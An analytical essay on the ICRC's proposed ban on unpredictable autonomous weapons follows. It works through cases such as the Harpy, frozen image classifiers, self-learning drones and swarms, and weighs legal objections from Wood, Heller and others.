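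The choice of target also helps, because an air-defence radar is always military. The ICRC listed military radars, along with missiles and naval vessels, as objects whose legal status is relatively stable. A civilian vehicle becomes a military objective when an army borrows it, but may lose that status before the weapon arrives. An identical vehicle on the next street may never have had it.

Radar signals can still be a poor guide to what the weapon will hit. A port might use the same model of radar for shipping that a navy uses for defence, or an enemy might set up a decoy transmitter. A seeker that measures radio signals also can't detect who lives beside the antenna. These problems grow with the length of the search. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the HARM, an anti-radar missile, has about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles between launch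 and detonation, while the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles. SIPRI gives nine hours for a newer version, the Harpy NG. IAI also advertises that users can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location, in which case the commander doesn't know what is near the target either.

On these assumptions, the Harpy's design passes the 2021 test, though a particular use might not. Its effects would be much harder to predict in a nine-hour search over a coast with ports and airfields than in a launch against a known belt of air defences in a desert. The ICRC's third recommendation, on limits of time, area and situation, seems to fit this weapon better than the ban.

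Public sources do not settle the matter because they do not give the contents of the list, if there is one. The weapon could be much less predictable if it accepts a loose match between signal and list than if it requires a strict one. There is also little evidence from combat. Bode and Watts say it remains unclear whether armed forces have fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. Azerbaijan used the Harop, an upgraded relative, against six Armenian targets in April 2016, including a bus full of volunteers, but SIPRI reports that a human operator was apparently in control of those attacks.

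### A drone with a frozen image classifier

Developers can freeze an image classifier after training it, so that its settings no longer change. The same picture will then always produce the same answer, and changes in the software cannot make test results out of date. Freezing therefore removes the objection that the ICRC raised in 2018 to weapons that keep learning. The classifier is still opaque, however, because frozen settings are as hard to interpret as changing ones.

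Few cases are documented, and the available documents are vague. In 2023 Bode and Watts examined public material on 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI technologies for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, had advertised "real-time image processing capabilities and machine learning algorithms" for strikes on fixed and moving targets. This description doesn't make clear whether the algorithms select the target or only help an operator follow it. The Kargu-2 would be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition only if the algorithms select the target.

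A weapon can also distinguish military from civilian vehicles even if its maker doesn't mention machine learning. According to SIPRI, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles. It reportedly uses high-resolution radar images to reject cars, buses and buildings. Before launch, the operator must assess whether civilians or friendly forces are in the area.

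#### Ten tanks and five hundred trucks

An example with invented numbers shows how the same frozen classifier can give very different results. Suppose it detects 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for tanks. Drones carrying it fly over an area with 10 tanks and 500 trucks, and there are enough drones to strike everything it identifies as a tank. On average, they will strike 9.5 tanks (95% of 10) and 10 trucks (2% of 500).

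| Invented case | Tanks triggering a strike | Trucks triggering a strike | Trucks as a share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 500 trucks, 2% error | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| 10 tanks, 500 trucks, 10% error | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |
| 10 tanks, 10 trucks, 2% error | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 tanks, no civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |

Even with a 2% error rate, slightly more than half of the strikes in the first case hit civilian trucks, because there are 50 trucks for every tank. If dust, an unfamiliar viewing angle or a new type of truck raises the error rate to 10%, the weapon hits 50 trucks. With the original error rate and only 10 trucks in the area, it would probably hit none, and with no civilian vehicles there, it cannot hit any.

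The software is the same in all four cases. The difference between 10 trucks and 50 comes from how well the design copes with field conditions, and the difference between 10 and none comes from the commander's choice of place. Predicting the effects requires both a laboratory test and a map of the area, which supports the ICRC's decision to write "designed or used".

If each truck has an independent 2% chance of triggering a strike, a commander can know before launch that the number of trucks attacked will usually be between 4 and 16, but not which trucks they will be. A drone that carries one warhead and attacks the first thing that triggers it is about as likely to hit a truck as a tank. In Holland Michel's terms, the weapon is technically predictable, because it performs as it did in testing, but operationally unpredictable.

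Even the total number of errors is predictable only if the errors are independent, which they may not be. The 2% might come entirely from one model of tanker truck that makes up 2% of the test traffic and that the classifier always mistakes for a tank. A convoy of 50 such trucks would then produce 50 strikes, instead of the one expected from a 2% error rate. Foreseeing this requires knowing what causes the errors, so that understanding is worth having even when the test record is good.

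A commander who knows a weapon's error rate and correctly expects to hit 10 civilian trucks may still be planning an indiscriminate attack. The 2021 test is mainly aimed at a different failure, in which the commander believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 10%.

#### How target recognition performs outside its test conditions

Panellists at a Red Cross workshop in February 2022 described image recognition as "brittle" and liable to fail unpredictably in real situations, according to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022). Researchers have since measured how large these failures can be.

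Some of the clearest figures concern synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground from radar echoes by day or night. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected more than 190,000 such images from the air, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle at five kinds of site. When they trained and tested recognition methods on separate images drawn from all the sites, the two best methods identified the correct vehicle type about 96% of the time. They then trained the methods on two open sites, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them in a city, a factory area and woodland. The methods' accuracy fell to between 13% and 34%.

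Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for the reason by hiding parts of the images. A network trained and tested on images with the vehicle blanked out still named the correct vehicle 63.3% of the time on the mixed-site test, where random guessing would score 2.5%, because it had learned to associate vehicles with the ground they stood on. In the change-of-site test, a network trained on whole images scored 96.8% on unseen images from the training sites and 22.8% at the new sites. Training and testing on the vehicle alone raised accuracy at the new sites to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network.

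The angle from which the radar looked down also affected accuracy. Shaya trained each network on the same number of images and tested it at angles missing from its training data. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Shaya's last experiment is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who plans to attack based on a classifier's answers. All 40 vehicle types appeared in the training data at a low angle, but only 30 also appeared at a steep one. At the steep angle, the network named the other 10 correctly 9% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle, where a person might have said "I don't know". When no type had steep-angle training images, it named those 10 correctly 22.4% of the time, so adding steep-angle images of only the other 30 made it worse at recognizing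 the missing 10.

These percentages cannot be used directly in the tank-and-truck calculation. The networks had to choose among 40 civilian types, and confusing two makes of van would not matter to a weapon looking for tanks. A designer could also let the software decline to answer when the viewing angle is unfamiliar, which is close to what Shaya recommends. But the experiments do show that a legal reviewer can infer very little about accuracy in a new place from a score of 96% under matched conditions.

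Detection accuracy also fell in tests with ordinary cameras and military vehicles, though by less. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it with mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds objects and names them correctly. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the vehicles were still plainly visible, and the detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart.

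Stein and colleagues recovered part of the loss by using an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9 without clearly harming performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. This worked well for foliage and netting. For multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, it helped only after they had tuned the generator on 14 pairs of pictures based on real examples. Developers can prepare for camouflage that they foresee and have samples of, but in war the enemy chooses the camouflage and may use a kind they have not seen.

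A European defence project tested how well civilian software could detect people and vehicles without any military training data. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames recorded at a military site in France and a test facility near Kongsberg in Norway. The detectors did not have to distinguish tanks from trucks. The best one reached an average precision of 29.3 out of 100, and on a stricter version of the measure none reached 10 for small objects seen from the air. Further training on civilian drone footage improved the results on aerial footage but worsened them on footage shot from the ground.

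The scores were low partly because a detector was penalised if its box around a tank left out the barrel. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military data is still crucial, and that what counts as "reasonable performance" in an operation is an open question that depends heavily on context. The word "sufficiently" in the ICRC's recommendation leaves the same question open.

#### Whether the ban covers it

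The evidence does not show that every weapon with a frozen classifier is unpredictable. If a drone attacks tanks in a closed area without civilians, its users can foresee the most important effects even if the classifier performs badly, because the worst result is a missed tank or a wasted munition (provided no friendly vehicles are there). If the drone flies over ordinary traffic, its users need an error rate measured in similar terrain, weather and traffic, and from similar angles. Without one, they are like the commander who does not know whether to expect 10 trucks or 50, and the drone does not meet the requirement that its effects can be "predicted".

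Whether the drone is "understood" is harder to judge. Nobody can read a network's settings like a list of radar signals, but Shaya found out what the network relied on by covering parts of the picture. Understanding comes in degrees, and a reviewer who asked for such tests would know far more than one who saw only the accuracy score. Shaya estimates that the tests require only two extra training runs for each setting. But they reveal general tendencies and may not explain why the classifier mistook a particular truck for a tank. On the stricter reading of the ban, this alone could be enough to prohibit the drone.

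Bode and Watts recommended a simpler rule, under which states would prohibit all machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions. Reviewers would not have to make these judgements, but the rule would also ban the drone that operates only where there are no civilians.

### A weapon whose targeting settings change after launch

The ICRC's background paper gives machine learning that alters targeting parameters over time as an example of opaque functioning. No weapon in Bode and Watts's survey is a clear case of this. STM's phrase about the Kargu-2 could describe software that finished learning in the factory or software that continues learning in flight. The example is therefore partly hypothetical, and whether the rule would ban such a weapon depends largely on what the learning changes and who controls the change.

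Some weapons switch between settings that people wrote in advance. SIPRI reports that the Harpy NG can work with several pre-programmed scenarios. A loitering munition that turns to secondary targets when it finds no primary ones behaves differently late in its flight. This makes it more complicated but not opaque, because a reviewer can read both target lists and the rule for switching between them.

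People may also update a weapon between missions, for instance by loading a newly trained classifier overnight. Each version stays the same during a mission, but each update needs its own tests and perhaps a legal review.

A weapon that keeps learning during its mission can make its tested error rate unreliable. Imagine a drone that begins with a tested 2% error rate and adds every vehicle it classifies as a tank to its stock of examples. If it wrongly accepts one truck with a hot engine, it becomes more likely to accept the next, and nobody is there to correct the label. The software might equally improve by adapting to the local light and dust. By evening the true rate could be 1% or 20%, so the user can no longer estimate how many trucks the drone will mistake for tanks. In a 2020 passage that Bode and Watts quote, Holland Michel warned that a system that adjusts itself in real time may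 acquire behaviours that nobody has tested. He wrote that the technique was already gaining favour as a way to improve performance in complex environments.

Such a drone fails all three parts of the test when used near civilians. Its users cannot know what rule it will apply in an hour, nor can they estimate its errors. Investigators would have to reconstruct its settings at the moment of the strike, and the explosion may have destroyed the record of them. It is the clearest candidate for the ban among the four examples, on either reading of the ICRC's "and".

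A designer could avoid this result by limiting how much the software can change. If the software can move its threshold for a match only between two values, testers can measure the error rate across that range and tell users the highest rate they found. The narrower the range, the more the weapon resembles one whose software is frozen. In its recommendation, the ICRC does not say how narrow the range must be.

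Even a frozen classifier can depend on a part of the weapon that adjusts itself. Thermal cameras automatically change their contrast as the scene changes, and *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that this could make a detector abruptly lose a target. Some detectors also performed worse when moved from one camera system to another. The ICRC was concerned about changes "in a way that affects the use of force", and automatic contrast control might meet that description if a strike depended on it. Banning a weapon for having an ordinary camera would be strange, so the test should presumably depend on how much the change can alter the weapon's effects and whether anyone has measured it.

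### A swarm

In a swarm, many drones exchange information and respond to one another. The group may behave in ways that no single drone's program specifies, much as a traffic jam can form without any driver planning it. In 2017 SIPRI described swarms of small unmanned aircraft as an emerging capability that research projects had tested but no one had formally deployed in operations. That description is nine years old, so it is not a reliable guide to what armed forces have today.

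The Brimstone missile is a simple, documented example of weapons that coordinate. According to SIPRI, missiles fired together can reduce the chance that several hit the same target, or can strike in a staggered order. This coordination affects which armoured vehicle each missile hits and when. It apparently does not add to the kinds of object the missiles can attack, so a user who can predict what kinds of object one missile will attack can predict the same for the group.

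Other forms of coordination could change what gets hit. For example, a swarm using the invented classifier might require two drones to agree before a strike. If their errors were unrelated, both would misread the same truck only 0.04% of the time (2% of 2%). Among 500 trucks, the average number struck would fall from 10 to 0.2, while the number of tanks struck would fall only from 9.5 to about 9. But identical drones carry identical software, so a truck's load that fools one will probably fool the other. If their errors overlap completely, the swarm will still strike 10 trucks on average.

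A different rule might make nearby drones join any attack that one of them begins. The number of trucks hit would stay at 10, but several warheads would land on each, putting people nearby in more danger. All these swarms use the same classifier, so testing one drone from any of them would give the same 2%. Their effects differ only because the drones follow different rules of interaction.

Testing the whole group is much harder than testing one aircraft. If each of ten drones sends a single message, the messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, and in a badly designed swarm the order could determine which drone attacks which target. The enemy may also jam some messages or shoot down some drones. Engineers can reduce the problem with fixed limits that no interaction between drones can override, such as a boundary, a maximum number of strikes or a rule that each drone must confirm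 the target for itself. With such limits, a swarm's overall effect might be predictable enough even though nobody could foresee its movements.

A strike by a drone swarm could be difficult to explain even if every drone ran on simple written rules. Investigators would need records from several aircraft, some of them destroyed, to find out which message set off the attack. The 2021 recommendation would ban a swarm if its users cannot put a limit on the effects that may result from the drones' interaction.

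The recommended ban also does not specify whether the "system" is a single drone or the whole swarm. The same problem arises over a larger area in the networks mentioned in the ICRC's background paper, where software for identifying targets may trigger separate weapons. A state that reviewed a single drone could find it predictable and learn nothing about behaviour that appears only when forty of them fly together.

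## Objections from lawyers and analysts, and the replies

The first outside comments on the ICRC's position, in May 2021, were mostly favourable. The objections come mainly from lawyers and philosophers who doubt that autonomous weapons need new prohibitions. Few of them examined the wording of the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Most were answering campaigners who wanted to ban far more, and some wrote before the ICRC took its position, so their arguments must be adapted somewhat to fit the ICRC's text.

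### The first reactions

Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* quotes Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who thought many states would "take their cues from the ICRC". He called the position nuanced because it drew on both advocacy groups and the US government's insistence on existing law. He predicted that if the recommendations gained support, the debate would turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

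Frank Sauer, of the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, called the announcement "potentially game-changing". He pointed out that the ICRC's stance had greatly affected the earlier talks on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and expected its "unambiguous recommendation" of binding rules to do the same. The ICRC was unambiguous about wanting a treaty, but Scharre's caution was more accurate on what the treaty would prohibit.

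Campaigners liked the recommendation's combination of prohibitions and regulation. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36, a British non-profit named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, saw an emerging consensus on this structure. It noted that the French defence ministry's ethics committee had also classed some systems as unacceptable and others as needing rules, and it hoped that a shared structure would end years of "people talking past each other".

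Article 36 also cited a UN panel's report on fighting in Libya in March 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 and similar munitions as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Article 36 took this as proof that such weapons were coming into use. The panel was less definite, saying that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It described what the munition could do but did not establish that one had selected a target by itself.

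Writing for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, Conboy said in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* that the ICRC's position "provides a structure for a future legal treaty". She added that states had adopted no weapons treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's active engagement. Both groups summarised the ban as covering "unpredictable" systems and left out the words "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", which cause most of the difficulty.

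### Whether the ban is redundant

The argument that existing law is enough predates the ICRC's position. Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, made it in reply to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the law might already prohibit some conceivable systems, but argued that using others would be unlawful only when it broke the ordinary rules. He also argued that Human Rights Watch had failed to appreciate how those rules deal with the problems it raised.

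One can also make this argument against the ICRC's narrower ban. A weapon that is indiscriminate by nature is already unlawful without a new treaty, and the rules on indiscriminate attacks already cover each misuse of any other weapon.

Wood (2025), a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, makes a more radical version of the objection in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants governs attacks, not weapons. A very large bomb can do enormous damage, but only some uses of it are indiscriminate. He thinks the same is true of even a primitive autonomous weapon, whose limitations simply mean it has fewer lawful uses.

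Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. Launching it where such vehicles are working could be unlawful, but it might be lawful if destroying the tanks were critical, no more discriminating weapon were available, and the expected harm to civilians were not excessive. He concludes that the principle of distinction cannot support a blanket ban on any existing or near-future autonomous weapon.

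If that is right, the ICRC's ban is not redundant, because it would prohibit weapons that the law now permits. But Wood's example works only because the commander knows what the weapon tends to mistake for a tank. A commander who cannot tell what will trigger the weapon cannot draw up the list of lawful uses. Wood also acknowledges that, under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, using a weapon that cannot be directed at a military objective is an indiscriminate attack.

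The best reply to the redundancy argument is that lawyers disagree about what existing law prohibits. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, reported on a workshop that SIPRI held in Stockholm in November 2022 with 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities. Every lawful attack must be aimed at a "specific military objective", but the experts could not agree on what that phrase means. Lawyers have traditionally taken it to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some participants thought it could also mean a class of objects, so that a weapon sent to find tanks would be aimed at a specific objective. Others warned that IHL forbids attackers to treat separate objectives as one, which might rule out a weapon programmed to strike several targets on one mission.

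Bruun and colleagues also point to a disagreement that the ICRC recorded in its study of customary law. Some hold that the ban on indiscriminate weapons by itself makes a weapon illegal, while others hold that a weapon is illegal only if a specific treaty or customary rule prohibits it. On the second view, an express ban on unpredictable weapons would change the law, even if every such weapon is indiscriminate.

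The 2021 sentence would resolve only part of this uncertainty. It would establish that unpredictability can be enough to make a weapon unlawful. But it would leave open whether "all tanks in this valley" is a specific military objective, because it covers a weapon's effects, not how precisely the user must define the target.

Another alternative to a treaty is for each state to rely on its own legal reviews. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) call properly conducted reviews a critical way to keep inherently unlawful weapons out of use and to restrict others to circumstances in which they can comply with the law predictably and reliably. But they found that few states had a record of such reviews and that no standard methods existed. The duty to conduct reviews has been in Additional Protocol I since 1977, so it is hard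 to assume that reviews alone will produce a common limit.

The redundancy objection therefore succeeds against only part of the ban. The ICRC itself says that a weapon is already unlawful if nobody can foresee or contain what it will hit in normal use, so the treaty would only confirm existing law for such weapons. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) argued that this confirmation would be useful because clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks. Developers would get these benefits only if they could tell from the rule which designs are legally safe to build.

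### What designers and reviewers can do with "sufficiently"

Bruun and colleagues found that most states and experts agree that a design or use may seriously impede compliance with IHL if it prevents the user from reasonably predicting the weapon's effects. They disagree about whether unpredictability can be a criterion for prohibition, since several states argue that the answer often depends on context. IHL also sets no figure for how accurately a weapon must recognise its targets, and the word "sufficiently" in the recommendation doesn't set one either.

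A defender of the ICRC can answer that the law of war has always used such words. It forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions, without giving numbers for either. Wood describes how lawyers apply these words. Under the Rendulic Rule, named after a case decided after the Second World War, they judge a commander on the information reasonably available to that commander at the time. A pilot and an infantryman may therefore face different demands in the same battle.

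This answer works better for the word "used" in the ICRC's sentence than for "designed". A commander applies "excessive" to one attack, with a map and intelligence reports at hand, but an engineer may have to decide what is "sufficiently" predictable years before anyone knows the battlefield or the enemy. The Rendulic Rule is little help to the engineer, since almost none of the relevant information exists yet.

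Legal reviewers have a partial solution, because they consider a weapon's intended use as well as its warhead and how it reaches the target. They might approve an anti-ship weapon only for waters without civilian traffic. The ban would then cover a design only if no reviewer could describe a realistic use in which the weapon's effects were predictable enough. This reading fits the rule on indiscriminate weapons, but the ICRC did not write it into the 2021 recommendation. Bruun and colleagues recommend a similar method, in which states work through specific scenarios instead of debating the rules in the abstract.

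Wood would replace a general threshold with a sliding scale. He asks whether a weapon "is predictable enough for a particular mission", and a less predictable weapon could lawfully be used for fewer missions. He adds that armed forces might lawfully use a weapon with severe limitations for a critical mission, where failure could bring operational or even strategic disaster.

Wood and the ICRC disagree about whether military advantage should count. On Wood's scale, an army can accept more uncertainty when it has more to gain. The ICRC's proposed prohibition would apply regardless of military advantage, as the ban on biological weapons does.

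The weak point in Wood's position is that a commander has to estimate civilian harm before weighing it against military advantage. If the best estimate for an attack is four civilian deaths, the commander can judge whether four is excessive. But if the true figure could be anything from none to two hundred, and nobody can say which is more likely, the commander has no estimate to weigh. The ICRC speaker whose talk SafeGround published made this point by asking how someone can assess a weapon's risks without knowing what it will hit, where and when.

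That is a good reason for having some threshold, but it does not establish where the threshold lies. Of the six objections, this one is the strongest against the recommendation's actual wording. The ICRC left states to settle the ban's scope, and until they did, two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

### Whether the law requires anyone to explain a strike

Soldiers who fire guided missiles usually can't explain how the seekers work, and IHL does not require them to. Critics of the ICRC's test can argue that a long record of realistic trials is enough to show whether users can direct a weapon and limit its effects, even if they don't understand its software.

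Wood's account of the commander's duty supports this argument. He writes that combatants must understand their systems "well enough to adequately judge the risks" of using them. They need to know what a weapon does reliably, what it does badly and whether it is likely to hit civilians. But he also thinks they should ask in which situations it would hit civilians "and why", which a test record alone may not reveal.

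*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) makes the fullest case for relying on performance. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, adopts the engineer M. L. Cummings's idea of "meaningful human certification". Before the attack, people first choose a lawful target or class of targets, then make sure that the weapon is technically capable of carrying out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. Someone who certifies a weapon can take time to study how reliably it worked on earlier missions, which an operator watching a screen in combat cannot do. The procedure does not require anyone to explain how the software reaches its results.

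The ICRC replies that reviewers cannot determine whether an opaque weapon is lawful. This is too strong as a claim about every opaque weapon, since good tests in the right conditions provide evidence. It is more convincing where conditions change. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium where participants discussed an enemy that put tyres on its tanks, so that sensors no longer recognised them as military. The other side had to update its software, and the enemy could then change the disguise again. An army might need to retrain its weapons in hours to keep up, and participants asked when an update requires a new legal review.

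If the retrained software now treats a heap of tyres on a large vehicle as a sign of a tank, it may also have begun to attack lorries that deliver tyres. Reviewers cannot detect this from the old test record, and a few hours leave little time for new trials. A reviewer who knew what the software had learned to look for could at least see the danger.

Bruun and colleagues report a position between the two sides on what the law now requires. States and experts seem to agree that users need some knowledge of how a system works and how it will interact with its surroundings, but they disagree about how much and what kind. This gives "understood" a basis in existing law if the standard is modest, but not "explained" if that means accounting for each individual strike.

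The ICRC included "explained" for the sake of accountability, and Heller disputes that reasoning too. He argues that unpunished deaths from autonomous weapons matter to the case only if the gap in accountability would be larger than the one that already exists when soldiers do the killing, and he sees no significant difference between the two. Much civilian harm already comes from honest mistakes. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan.

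Heller's comparison is fair for criminal trials, since a soldier who makes a reasonable mistake is generally not a war criminal either. But investigators can question the soldier and learn what went wrong, even if the soldier's memory is poor, and then change the training or the orders. If nobody can work out why a weapon struck an ambulance, the army may not know whether the next weapon will do the same.

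This objection is right that existing law contains no duty to explain, though states could still choose to add one. It also conflicts with the redundancy objection, because a ban that merely repeats the law cannot also add a requirement to it. A critic can consistently make both objections only by arguing that "predicted" repeats existing law while "explained" adds to it.

### The comparison with human error

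The ICRC refused to compare machines with soldiers, but Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, think the comparison is unavoidable. They quote the ICRC's argument that protecting civilians and fighters who surrender requires humans to make difficult judgements in context. This assumes, they write, that human soldiers can reliably make those judgements. They treat the question of whether soldiers or machines do better as empirical, not ethical or legal.

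Their evidence concerns mistakes made by human soldiers. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. They cite research attributing 80 to 85% of such accidents to human cognitive errors. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make soldiers worse at recognising what they see. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy tend to assume an unknown vehicle is an enemy one. In one set of experiments, people who were able to use a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns.

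Trabucco and Heller apply this to two scenes. In one, a civilian truck carrying building supplies is in an area where enemy forces operate. In the other, women are cutting grass with metal sickles near the site of earlier attacks. For each scene, they list what an attacker would have to recognise, for example that the sickles are not rifles, and suggest that machines might eventually recognise these things better than soldiers.

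Comparing soldiers with machines requires error rates, which these figures do not provide. Friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 vehicles lost, which shows that the enemy destroyed few of them. But the count omits most of the American gunners' correct decisions, so it cannot show how often they misidentified what they saw. There are no matching figures for machines either, and Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that no systematic comparison exists. They propose a research programme to carry one out, covering the current abilities of humans and machines and how each might improve.

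Heller's longer article extends the argument to the people who supervise weapons. In one study, naval air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusions, and experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Operators may also trust a system too much or too little, and they are likely to make mistakes when they have to switch suddenly from idle monitoring to an urgent decision. Heller writes that, in terms of compliance with the law, "humans are the problem, not the solution", and he therefore prefers decisions made calmly before the battle to control during it.

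This criticism mostly concerns the ICRC's third recommendation, which calls for effective supervision and timely intervention, and has less force against the ban on unpredictable weapons. To certify that a weapon performs at least as well as soldiers, someone must predict how often it will make mistakes where the army will use it. A weapon that fails the "predicted" part of the ICRC's test would therefore also fail Heller's certification. Trabucco and Heller's warning that a ban could condemn civilians to more deaths than necessary is about a permanent ban on all autonomous weapons. Under the ICRC's rule, by contrast, a weapon would become lawful once people could sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects, provided it did not target people.

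Wood offers a harder case, which fits the ICRC's preferred comparison between people using autonomous weapons and people using other weapons. An enemy headquarters in a city has five to ten civilians among its staff. Wood assumes that its military importance could justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably mistake some brooms for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols, and is expected to kill three to five civilians.

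Wood argues that the law requires using the drone here, because attackers must choose the means that do less harm to civilians. If his numbers are right, the ICRC was wrong to say that autonomous weapons always make it harder to limit the effects of an attack. His reasoning depends on treating the headquarters as the target of the whole operation, so that the cleaner's death counts as incidental harm even though the drone aimed at him. Wood calls the legal point controversial, and it would be much less persuasive if the drone were searching a whole district.

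But the attacker in this example knows the drone's weaknesses in detail, including the one involving brooms. The drone's effects are well predicted and fairly well explained, so the ban on unpredictable weapons would probably not apply. The ICRC's separate ban on targeting people would prohibit the attack instead.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) challenged Heller's view of human soldiers in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a critical commentary on his article. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied to them and to a further response by Bo. The dispute is more about what people contribute to decisions in war than about how predictable a weapon must be.

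### Weapons with learned components

The ICRC's background paper gives machine learning as its main example of what makes a weapon hard to understand and predict, so a reader might conclude that the ban covers every weapon with a learned component and is therefore too broad.

Wood argues that autonomous weapons are not unpredictable in any "fundamental or total way", though he accepts that software which works with probabilities makes them harder to predict. He says people can narrow the range of outcomes through the weapon's design, the choice of warhead and the conditions they set for an attack. He also complains that critics define autonomous weapons broadly enough to include homing torpedoes and ships' anti-missile guns, then describe the whole group as unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Most of these weapons attack only objects, and many never have to make that distinction.

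The breadth of the ban matters more as artificial intelligence spreads in autonomous weapons. In an article for *CQ Researcher*, the ICRC (2026) observed that developers were building it into how these weapons select and engage targets. A ban on all such weapons would cover a growing share of new ones.

The prohibition concerns a weapon's effects, not its type of software, so the wording does not support so broad a reading. For example, an engineer might add a trained image recogniser to an anti-radar munition that has a fixed list of signals. The recogniser can only cancel a strike, for instance when the transmitter appears to be on a hospital roof. Even if nobody can say exactly why it cancels one strike and not another, the munition can now hit only part of what it could hit before, so its worst effects are no harder to predict.

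A reviewer who banned this munition for containing a neural network would remove the safer version and leave the cruder one in service. The 2021 sentence avoids that result if it is read as a rule about effects. This defence is weaker under the ICRC's later wording, which applies the test to a weapon's "functioning and effects", because the recogniser's functioning remains opaque even if it does no harm.

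The objection holds on one reading of the 2021 text. If a weapon is prohibited for failing any one of the rule's requirements, and if "explained" means giving the reason for each strike or cancelled strike, very few weapons with a trained recogniser would pass. States could avoid this by requiring only enough explanation to investigate a suspected violation, which is what the ICRC's argument about accountability calls for. Otherwise, the objection applies to a loose reading of the background paper, not to the rule.

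### Predictable weapons that kill people

Many campaigners make the opposite objection, that the ban covers too little. A sentry gun might fire at anyone who crosses a painted line. Its makers, reviewers and users all understand it, and they can predict whom it will shoot and explain every death afterwards. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover such a gun, although it would shoot a lost child as readily as a soldier.

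IHL would still forbid most uses of this gun, since a weapon can be both predictable and indiscriminate. The deeper objections apply even to a gun that makes no such mistakes, so making weapons more predictable would not answer them. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a passage Heller quotes that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Stop Killer Robots, the coalition for which Conboy wrote, says that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points.

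The ICRC agreed, so it recommended a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its background paper cites Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), which explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a person is not protected, and that protected people include anyone who is unconscious, wounded and defenceless, or clearly trying to surrender. The unpredictability rule does cover too little by itself, but that objection doesn't apply to the recommendations as a whole. It would apply if states adopted only the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC was still asking for both bans in 2026.

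The separate ban also has critics. Wood points out that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so an attacker does not have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Raised hands and dropped weapons are patterns a machine can learn, and he says some existing systems already recognise them. The ICRC had argued that people surrender, or react to wounds, in too many different ways for a target profile to cover. Both can be right, because a machine may recognise the standard gestures but miss a man too badly hurt to raise his arms.

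Heller disputes the ICRC's ethical argument that machines remove "the possibility for restraint", meaning a soldier's freedom not to kill even when the law allows it. He replies that most modern killing happens at a distance, where the attacker never sees a face, and that about 90% of soldiers in the Vietnam War shot at the enemy in combat. He also argues that mercy can endanger a soldier's own side. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers frightened away an unsuspecting German instead of shooting him, and their sergeant was angry because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. But restraint can be uncommon, as Heller's figures show, and still matter to the people it saves.

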